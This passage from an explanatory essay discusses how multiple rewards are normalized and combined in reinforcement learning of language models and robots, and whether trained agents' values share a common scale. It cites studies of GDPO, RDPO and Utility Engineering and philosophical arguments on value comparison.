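*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also scales each reward separately, with the further aim of making the model learn more from an answer that is better on two rewards than from one that is better on only one. Suppose a model gives two answers to a prompt, and there are two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. In one group, the better answer earns one reward and the worse answer earns none. In a second group, the better answer earns both rewards and the worse answer earns none. GRPO divides by the spread of the total reward, so it gives advantages of about 0.71 and −0.71 in both groups. Separate scaling gives the same advantages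 in the first group but about 1.41 and −1.41 in the second. GDPO then rescales all the advantages in a batch together, which stops them from growing as the designer adds rewards.

They first tested this on models learning to use software tools, with one reward for making the right calls and another for following the required format. The smaller of their two models made accurate calls 32.8% of the time with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, averaged over five runs. It followed the format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The larger model showed smaller differences.

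Their experiments with mathematics show that putting rewards on the same scale doesn't guarantee equal progress on each. The models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Writing less is easier than solving harder problems. In one model's training run, the length reward approached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness initially fell. This happened with both methods, although GDPO later recovered more of the lost accuracy.

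Liu and colleagues then tried to prioritize correctness by reducing the weight on length. For a larger model working on difficult competition problems, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the rate of responses over the length limit by no more than 1.3 percentage points under either method. The rate clearly increased only when they lowered the weight to 0.25.

Giving the length reward only to short responses with correct answers worked better. The table gives the results for the same model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

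| Training | Correct answers | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with the revised length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO with the revised length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the original rewards, both methods made responses shorter but somewhat less accurate. Only GDPO with the revised reward was more accurate than the original model. After the revision, reducing the weight on length steadily increased the number of long responses, as a designer would expect.

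The revision changed the value itself as well as its scale. The original reward ranked a short wrong answer above a long one, but the revised reward treats them as equally bad, a change that no positive affine transformation could produce. While an agent is still learning, a reward's weight may not reflect its intended priority even when the rewards have equal variance, because variance within a group of answers doesn't measure how easily the model can improve.

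### Tiny differences at full size

For each prompt, GRPO-style scaling measures a reward's spread only among the answers to that prompt. Suppose four answers score 0, 1, 0 and 1 for correctness, and 0.500, 0.501, 0.500 and 0.501 for style. Scaling each reward separately makes the two sets of scores identical, so a difference of 0.001 in style counts as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. If such small differences are only noise in the reward model, that noise influences training as much as correctness does. Some of it will cancel out over many prompts, but it makes each update less reliable.

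Separate scaling can also reduce the effect of noise. *MO-GRPO* includes a test in which a model chooses among 50 actions and receives three rewards. All three reflect the same underlying quality of the action, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10 for the first reward and 0.1 for the third. When the rewards were added directly, the first reward's noise obscured the other two, and the model learned slowly or not at all from the more accurate rewards. Separate scaling worked much better because the reward with the widest spread was also the least informative. If a reward with a narrow spread were mostly random, separate scaling would amplify its noise instead.

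Skewed rewards cause a different problem. Suppose only one of sixteen answers is correct. Its scaled score is about 3.9, while each wrong answer scores about −0.26. The correct answer accounts for half of the scores' total absolute value, so any of its accidental features can have a large effect on the update. Giving it that much weight is reasonable if it is correct for a good reason, but less so if it was a lucky guess.

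*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents RDPO, a method meant to correct for both skewed and correlated rewards. RDPO first arranges each group's scores along a bell curve according to their order and the gaps between them, compressing large gaps so that no single answer stands out too far. Like the S-shaped curve that Baker considered, this step can change preferences over gambles.

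RDPO then transforms the rewards so that they are no longer correlated. This step, called whitening, multiplies the list of scaled rewards by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. It is meant to stop the sum from counting the same information twice.

The mathematics of whitening limits what it can do. Suppose two rewards, A₁ and A₂, each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. After whitening, their sum is

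(A₁ + A₂)/√(1 + ρ)

When two rewards have equal spreads, their sum after whitening gives the same ranking as the original sum. Whitening changes the size of the total relative to totals from other tasks, but not the balance between the two rewards. Three of the four tasks on which Bai and colleagues trained their models had only two rewards, so any benefit on those tasks must come from the size of the totals or from spreads that weren't quite equal.

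Whitening can change the balance among three rewards. Suppose two have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is uncorrelated with both. Before whitening, the sum of the similar pair has a standard deviation of about 1.95, compared with 1 for the third reward. Whitening reduces the pair's standard deviation to about 1.41. Splitting one concern into two similar rewards still increases its influence, but by less than it would without whitening.

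The experimental results are mixed. Bai and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan first compared the methods on a small language model. The table gives three of the model's benchmark scores.

| Training | Instruction following | Competition mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | 59.6 | 30.1 |
| GRPO | 76.5 | 60.2 | 26.1 |
| GDPO | 78.6 | 58.5 | 24.0 |
| RDPO | 83.6 | 60.4 | 21.5 |

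The model trained with RDPO scored highest on instruction following but lowest on creative writing. The bell-curve step alone gave a creative writing score of 27.5 and whitening alone gave 25.2. Each beat GDPO alone, but the combination did not. On a much larger model, creative writing rose from 70.6 before training to 82.5 with GRPO and 89.0 with RDPO. Bai and colleagues report no GDPO result for the larger model, so we can't separate the effect of decorrelation from that of scaling the rewards separately.

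### Freezing the statistics

Some systems avoid narrow normalization by measuring each reward's spread once. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer medical questions using rewards for accuracy, usefulness, formatting and other qualities. Before reinforcement learning begins, they run the model on a set of test questions and record the mean and standard deviation of each reward. They keep these figures fixed throughout training, reasoning that a model's behaviour changes quickly at the start and constantly updated statistics would keep changing the training target. They also limit each scaled score to a range such as −5 to 5.

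A frozen unit also avoids inflating tiny differences. If the standard deviation of the style reward was 0.2 before training, a difference of 0.001 between two answers becomes 0.005, whatever the other answers to that prompt look like. However, the unit may become outdated. If the model learns to follow the format almost every time, a frozen unit gives a rare failure the same penalty as before, while GRPO-style scaling would make the penalty larger.

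Xu and colleagues then tried to give the rewards equal influence by adjusting their weights at each step. Their program calculated every reward's share of the total and reduced the weight of any reward whose share was too large. The weights and scores swung up and down, and the model largely stopped using its image-search tool partway through training. They explain that formatting improved quickly, so the program cut the weight on formatting and increased the weight on medical reasoning. The model wasn't yet able to improve its reasoning much, so the larger weight mainly amplified noise. Formatting then got worse, and the cycle began again.

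This result is weaker evidence against variance normalization than it may appear, because the program equalized the rewards' averages, not their spreads. The frozen scaling puts these averages close to zero at the start of training, which makes the shares very unstable. If two rewards with equal weights average 0.02 and 0.01, their shares are two thirds and one third. If the second average falls to −0.01, the shares become 2 and −1. Adding a constant to a reward would also change its share, even though it wouldn't change which answer has the higher total.

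The method they preferred does not give every reward equal influence. It increases a reward's weight when the model scores far below the designers' target for that reward or appears unreliable on it, and reduces the weight of rewards that are strongly correlated with others. The designers' targets therefore partly replace equal influence as a way of balancing the rewards. Doctors compared the two methods on 100 difficult questions. They preferred the new method's answers 32 times and the equal-share method's 15 times, and rated the rest as ties. The number of severe errors fell from 21 to 9.

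### Keeping the designer's ratios

In robotics, rewards often differ in size on purpose, and scaling them separately removes those differences. A designer might give a walking robot a large reward for moving forward and a small penalty for using energy, then adjust the numbers until it walks well. Giving the two rewards equal variance would undo this tuning, and the robot might learn to save energy by standing still.

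Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, calculate a separate advantage for each reward and subtract its mean, but divide all the advantages by the same number, the standard deviation of their sum. This preserves the rewards' relative sizes and gives the total a variance of 1, which keeps training stable.

They deal with conflicts between rewards in a different way. Each reward implies a direction in which to adjust the robot's control network. When a secondary reward, such as saving energy, pulls against a reward for the task itself, their method removes the part of the secondary adjustment that points the opposite way. If g is the secondary adjustment and h is the task's, it replaces g with

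g − (g·h/|h|²)·h

where g·h is the dot product, which is negative when the two conflict. For example, if g is (−1, 2) and h is (1, 0), the result is (0, 2). The secondary reward can still influence the network in ways that don't interfere with the task. This resembles putting the task first and letting the other values choose among whatever it leaves open, except that it applies to each small step of training and not to the final choice.

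On 13 simulated robot tasks, the method improved results by an average of 4.6% over PPO, a standard training algorithm, and it tended to help more where the rewards conflicted more. PPO also keeps the ratios between the rewards, because it adds them before scaling the total. The improvement must therefore come from how the new method handles conflicts, so it doesn't show that keeping the ratios is better than equalizing them.

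## Do learned values already have a common scale?

Engineers who normalize rewards during training choose a scale before the agent has learned its values. A trained agent already makes trade-offs, so its values may already share a scale. If they do, rescaling them could be a mistake, depending on what the normalization is for.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes three aims. A normalization might describe how values really compare, specify how much they ought to count in decisions whatever the true comparison is, or supply a convention for values that can't be compared. The same aims arise in comparisons between people. One economist might claim that everyone's best outcomes are equally good for them and everyone's worst outcomes equally bad. Another might accept that one person has far stronger preferences than anyone else, but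 scale those preferences down because it would be unfair for that person to determine what society does. A third might deny that there is any fact about whose preferences are stronger, and equalize the ranges so that people can reach a fair agreement.

Evidence of how an agent actually trades one value against another could show that a description of how its values compare is false. It would not refute a proposal to change how much those values count, which has to be judged on different evidence.

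### Values that meet in one network

Suppose training produces a version of the software assistant that scores each option by adding its finishing score to five times its caution score, then picks the option with the highest total. This assistant weighs one point of caution the same as five points of finishing, so r is 5 and it chooses b.

If we know every option's finishing and caution scores, we can work out r from the assistant's choices among gambles. Option e has a total of 50. A gamble with a 3/8 chance of a and a 5/8 chance of d has an expected total of 3/8 × 100 + 5/8 × 20 = 50, so the assistant is indifferent between the two. With any other r, it would be indifferent at a different probability.

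For this assistant, range normalization gives an r of 10 and variance normalization gives 15.5. Both are wrong as descriptions of how its values compare. Imposing an r of 15.5 would also replace an assistant that does most of its task with one that idles. A designer might have a good reason to want the more cautious assistant, but that reason couldn't come from the assistant's existing values. A convention for comparing the values is also unnecessary, because the comparison already exists.

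However, we can't work out the assistant's component values from its choices. We can split the same totals into finishing and caution, or into two other values, which we can call thoroughness and boldness. Thoroughness is finishing plus ten times caution. Boldness is minus five times caution, so it is higher for less cautious options.

| Option | Finishing | 5 × caution | Thoroughness | Boldness | Total |
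|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| b | 90 | 20 | 130 | −20 | 110 |
| c | 80 | 20 | 120 | −20 | 100 |
| d | 0 | 20 | 40 | −20 | 20 |
| e | 0 | 50 | 100 | −50 | 50 |
| f | 0 | 20 | 40 | −20 | 20 |

Both pairs add up to the same totals, so the assistant's choices can't be evidence for one description over the other. But the two pairs produce different winners when we normalize them. Scaling finishing and caution to equal ranges leaves b as the winner. Scaling thoroughness (range 90) and boldness (range 50) to equal ranges has the same effect as setting r to 1, so a wins. A designer who wants to give the assistant's values equal influence must therefore first decide what those values are, which isn't necessary if the designer keeps the trained trade-offs.

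Evidence from inside the network could support the first description, for example if disabling one part made the assistant choose based only on finishing. But some networks may not have separate parts that correspond to values. Shard theory suggests also looking at the assistant's training history.

### Exchange rates that change with the context

If shards activate to different degrees in different contexts, a trained agent may have more than one exchange rate. Suppose r is 5 in ordinary tasks but rises to 20 whenever a warning appears on the screen. In an ordinary task, the assistant would give up 1 point of caution for 10 points of finishing. After a warning, it would give up 15 points of finishing to get that point of caution back, leaving it with the same caution as before and 5 fewer points of finishing.

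The change may be justified. If warnings appear when actions are more dangerous, the gaps in caution between options really are larger. Quadrupling every gap in caution has the same effect on the totals as quadrupling r, so we can't tell from the assistant's choices alone whether its values changed or its estimate of the danger did. If only the estimate changed, the assistant still has a single scale. If the warning is irrelevant to the danger, the assistant has two scales, and a designer who wanted it to behave consistently would have to choose one or find a compromise.

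Two values may also never be active at the same time. An assistant might care about politeness only when writing emails and about tidiness only when writing code. Its choices in those tasks don't show how much tidiness it would give up for politeness. If it later had to divide an hour between improving an email and improving some code, its decision would imply an exchange rate. But training would never have tested that rate, and a small change in the wording of the request might change it. The rate would describe what the agent does, but give us little reason to think the agent values the two in that proportion.

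### Adding values or taking turns

A common scale matters only if an agent adds its values. It could instead follow one value on some occasions and another on others, as the random dictator does. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = π₁·P₁(x over y) + π₂·P₂(x over y) + …

where π₁ is the probability that the first value controls the choice and P₁ is the probability that this value would pick x. Multiplying the first value's scores by a thousand might move P₁ closer to 0 or 1, but it wouldn't change π₁. Large numbers can't let one value take over such an agent.

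Offered a, b and e, the assistant with an r of 5 always chooses the compromise, b. An assistant that considered only finishing half the time and only caution the other half would always choose a or e instead.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports signs of such mixtures in language models. Seven models chose repeatedly between jokes, between people to sacrifice in a car accident, between cities by population and between isotopes by half-life. If a model had one ranking and equal, independent noise affected every option, its choices would follow a rule. Whenever it picked A over B and B over C at least half the time, it would pick A over C at least as often as it made either of the other choices. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule by more than chance could explain. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete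 rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

A mixture of rankings usually predicted choices between new pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest improvements on half-lives and the moral dilemmas. The dilemmas required one to about five rankings, depending on the model.

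These rankings may not be values. One model ranked Denver third in population out of 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues also have no independent evidence that the models contain separate rankings, and they acknowledge that noise affecting several options together could look similar. A model that added its values at an exchange rate that varied between occasions could also make inconsistent choices. Still, their results are a reason to check whether a model adds its values before looking for the scale it uses.

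### Noise as a unit

A common scale is harder to find when we have inferred each value separately. If we watch the assistant only in tasks where the options differ on a single value, we can't determine that value's unit from its choices, so we can't determine r either.

Models of noisy choice seem to offer a way out. A Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, assumes that an option's utility varies from one occasion to the next, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

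P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given number. Multiplying every μ and every σ by ten changes none of the probabilities, so we still need a convention. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) sets σ to 1 for every option when it fits a model of this kind to a language model's choices. An option that leads another by 1 unit then wins about 76% of the time, and one that leads by 2 units wins about 92% of the time. The noise has become the unit.

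Whether this puts two values on a meaningful common scale depends on where the noise comes from. Suppose the assistant adds finishing to five times caution, then adds noise to the total. If a 10-point lead in finishing wins 76% of the time, so does a 2-point lead in caution. Using these leads as units gives r = 10/2 = 5, the assistant's actual exchange rate.

But the noise might arise separately in each value. Suppose that when two options differ on only one value, the assistant picks the better one 76% of the time if the gap is 10 points of finishing or 1 point of caution. The estimated r is then 10, and b wins. If the assistant judged caution twice as precisely, a gap of half a point of caution would be enough to produce the same 76%, so the estimated r would rise to 20 and e would win. The assistant would then give up its task because it judged caution more reliably, even if caution mattered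 no more to it than before.

Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words, can have a similar effect. In a simple model of sampling, halving the temperature doubles the effect of every gap in utility, so a language model that picked an option 73% of the time would now pick it 88% of the time. If we used the noise as the unit but measured finishing at the original temperature and caution at half of it, caution would count for twice as much. At a temperature of zero, the language model would always pick the better option, so there would be no noise to use as a unit.

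### Measured utilities in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) estimated the utilities of 23 language models, all available by the end of 2024. The models chose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers asked for 20 answers to each question, half with the outcomes in reverse order. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome's utility a mean and a standard deviation. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92% of its choices on new pairs.

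Because the models compared very different outcomes directly, these utilities share a scale within each model. A model's choice between money and a scientific discovery, for example, gives some evidence of how it trades one against the other. Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the distances between utilities were meaningful. They asked models to compare lotteries with other outcomes, then checked whether a lottery's fitted utility matched the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The match improved as models became more capable. This matters because noise in a model's choices and its choices about gambles are separate ways of measuring distance, and they could have given different results.

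They also found that a linear formula could predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and that the predictions were more accurate for larger models. This suggests that larger models represent something like a single utility, although a formula can extract information that a model doesn't use when it chooses.

Other tests in the paper provide less evidence about the unit. The fitted means at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99, but a correlation stays the same when we multiply all of one set of numbers by ten. The result therefore shows that the pattern of preferences was stable, but leaves open whether the unit was. The paper also finds that more capable models have more similar utilities, but its measure of similarity ignores the overall size of the numbers, so it can't show whether one model has stronger preferences than another about everything. Mazeika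 and colleagues add that models are hard to compare because each may assume a different starting point. For example, a model that believes cancer has already been cured may put little value on news of a cure.

The noise in these experiments also isn't purely random. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it always picked whichever came first. When the sum was $1,000 or $10,000, its choices followed the outcomes more consistently. The researchers interpret picking the first option as a way to express indifference, because averaging over both orders made the utilities better at predicting other choices. If a model picks the first option unless the second is better by some margin, then averaged over both orders it picks the better option 50% of the time when the gap is smaller than the margin and 100% of the time when it is larger. The noise unit would then partly measure the strength of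 the model's habit of picking the first option.

Exchange rates avoid the problem of units, because rescaling every utility by the same factor leaves them unchanged. For each good X, the paper fits a curve

U(N units of X) = a·ln N + b

and then finds the amounts of two goods with equal utility. On this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Such rates can make small differences in utility look large. If two goods have the same a but their b differs by 0.5, the exchange rate is e^(0.5/a). That is about 1.6 when a is 1 but about 12 when a is 0.2. A model that pays little attention to the number of lives could therefore show an extreme exchange rate despite a weak preference between the countries. If the two curves have different values of a, the rate also changes with the number of lives.

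### Do the measurements carry over?

Using the same unit in two contexts helps only if the agent uses it consistently. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether language models use dollars consistently. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. In separate questions, they asked for the most the person would pay for an item and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

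The two kinds of answer should be consistent. Suppose a person would pay up to $300 for a flight that costs $200, and up to $250 for another that costs $180. The first leaves the person $100 better off and the second $70, so the second would have to be $30 cheaper to match the first. Ford and colleagues found large disagreements between the two kinds of answer, even after averaging over repeated questions. No single set of dollar values could reproduce both, so dollars would not give us a reliable exchange rate between a value inferred from one kind of question and a value inferred from the other. However, the models were predicting someone else's preferences, so the results don't directly show that their own preferences are inconsistent.

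Preferences measured by asking a model to choose may also not influence its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models that predicted about 94% of choices between new pairs. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Language-model judges compared work done for an outcome the writer ranked highly with work done for one it ranked low. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is consistent with no effect.

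The models could improve their work, since an instruction to try hard produced the better piece 77% of the time. They also did worse when winning would fund something harmful. But developers had probably trained the models to avoid those harmful causes, so this response may have been a learned reaction to certain topics. The models may also have doubted that the imaginary sponsor would fund anything. The experiment shows that an exchange rate measured in one kind of task may not apply in another, but it doesn't show that the models' stated preferences are meaningless.

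When values are inferred separately, the best way to put them on a common scale is to find choices in which they conflict. A gamble like the one between a and d would determine the exchange rate between finishing and caution, and repeating the test in other contexts would show whether the rate is stable. If no such choices are available, scaling the values to equal variance or equal noise can serve as a convention, though neither measures how much the agent cares about each value.

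### Merging values on reflection

An agent or its designer may also want to change the agent's trade-offs. A person who is strongly afraid of flying might not want that fear to influence their plans, and a designer might regret how a reward shaped an assistant. Describing the existing scale accurately doesn't settle how much each value ought to count.

Armstrong has proposed a programme for putting human preferences on a common scale and adding them up. It starts from partial preferences, which compare two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarizes the next steps. The programme sorts the preferences into levels, with preferences about the world at the bottom and preferences about one's own preferences above them. It then combines them from the top down, updating the method after each level. For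 example, if someone wants to be less fearful, the programme gives their fears less weight before adding them to their other preferences.

Armstrong expects that adding up a person's preferences will produce compromises between most of those that conflict. For example, an altruist with violent urges might give to charity and play aggressive online games. He would set the weights using the intensity of each preference and, where possible, the person's own mental exchange rates. He would give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, because people's concepts may break down there.

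This lets a person's considered judgements correct a scale that they just happen to have. But preferences about preferences also differ in strength, so the programme has to put them on a common scale too. At the highest level, no further preference can determine how to do this, so Armstrong falls back on a standard method chosen by the designer. He accepts that a designer could carry out the programme in many ways, and hopes that the differences between them won't matter much and that every version will avoid disasters. The six-option example gives some reason to worry about the first hope, since the choice between range and variance normalization determines whether the assistant does most of its task or none of it.

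Equal say is one candidate for the standard method, and *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends it as a form of neutrality. If we are very confident in any moral theory, our decision method shouldn't generally recommend acts that are terrible according to that theory. By analogy, an agent with several values shouldn't routinely do very badly on a value to which it gives most of the weight. More speculatively, the paper suggests that its methods could also combine goods that can't be compared, such as human wellbeing and the environment when a government considers development projects. This case is closer to an agent's situation than moral uncertainty is, because both goods can matter at once.

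But neutrality is less attractive once an agent has views about what matters. The agent could express those views through unequal weights, but the comparison between values would then come from the weights instead of the normalization, which was supposed to provide it.

Another option is to weight each value by the strength it acquired in training. This leaves the agent as it is and may preserve useful information, since training tends to strengthen whatever earned reward. But it also preserves accidents, because a reward with a wide spread can shape a model more than its designers intended, as readability did in the translation experiment. We have no special reason to defer to the resulting trade-off. The strength of a learned value is therefore some evidence of how much it should count, but weaker evidence when we know that an arbitrary scale produced it.

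### The same scores in a different order

Armstrong's *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (2017) tries to justify equal scaling in a special case without assuming that values deserve equal say. The argument applies when two utility functions can be rescaled to give the options the same set of scores in a different order. It supposes that the agent thinks each function is equally likely to be its own.

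| Strategy | First function | Second function | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Z | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

We can redescribe this as uncertainty about facts. In this version, three outcomes are worth 0, 2 and 3 on a single utility function. The agent knows these values but not which strategy leads to which outcome. Strategy X yields either 0 or 2, Y either 2 or 3, and Z either 3 or 0. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer would choose Y. The same reasoning works when the probabilities are unequal, and Armstrong concludes that the agent should add the two functions on this scale.

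Owen Cotton-Barratt objected in a comment that the argument seems to get something for nothing, by turning a kind of uncertainty we don't know how to handle into one we do. He suspected that the way the argument pairs strategies with outcomes hid a comparison, and that a different pairing would generally give a different recommendation. Armstrong replied that the recommendation would be the same. He is right about this, because relabelling the outcomes doesn't change how much each function contributes to a strategy's average.

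The suspicion behind the objection still seems correct, but we introduce the comparison when we rescale the functions so that their scores match. The first function multiplied by ten would represent the same preferences, but Strategy Z would then average 15 and Y 11.5, so the agent would choose Z. To treat the two functions as one function with its outcomes rearranged, we have to assume that the best outcome on one is as good as the best on the other. Preferences alone don't support that assumption, just as they didn't for the two travellers.

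The argument does show that we have no reason to treat the two functions differently if the scores are all we have to go on, which supports equal scaling as a convention. But it covers few cases. It doesn't cover the assistant's, because three of the options tie on finishing and four tie on caution, so no rescaling can make the two sets of scores match.

### Asking about the trade-off directly

The philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr proposed in 2020 that people who are unsure about morality could do without moral theories. They would divide their credence between more direct hypotheses about what they should prefer, rather than between theories such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and then maximize expected value. They would therefore not need to compare one theory's units with another's. The assistant's designer would instead have to ask how many points for finishing should equal one point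 for caution.

*Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr, argues that Carr's method doesn't remove the difficulty of justifying value comparisons, because that difficulty isn't specific to theories. It also argues that people can still use the method.

The problem from the comparison of humans with chickens returns if, for example, the designer gives a 50% probability that r should be 1 and a 50% probability that it should be 25. If a point of finishing is worth the same under both hypotheses, a point of caution is worth 13 points of finishing on average, and b scores higher. If a point of caution is worth the same under both, a point of finishing is worth 1 or 0.04 points of caution, or 0.52 on average. That makes r about 1.9, and a scores higher. Even after stating each trade-off directly, the designer must still decide what stays constant between the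 hypotheses.

The designer could also work backwards from judgements about particular cases, as Jacob Ross suggested for moral theories in 2006. If the designer thinks the assistant should choose b over a, r must be above 2.5, and if they also think it should choose b over e, r must be below 15. If they think 8 points of finishing are worth losing 1 point of caution, the upper limit falls to 8. These judgements rule out variance normalization's 15.5 and range normalization's 10 but allow the trained value of 5. Any r between 2.5 and 8 leads to the same choice among the six options, so the designer doesn't need an exact figure for this decision.

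Such judgements can be unreliable, and they don't explain why the values compare as they do. They may also conflict, and then the designer must give one up. An agent's own judgements are also weaker evidence because they come from the same training as its values. But judgements can reflect what finishing and caution are and why they matter, while a rule based only on the spread of the scores can't. Where the judgements are stable across contexts and different ways of asking, they are a better guide than equal range or equal variance. A normalization is then most useful for choosing among the exchange rates that the judgements leave open.
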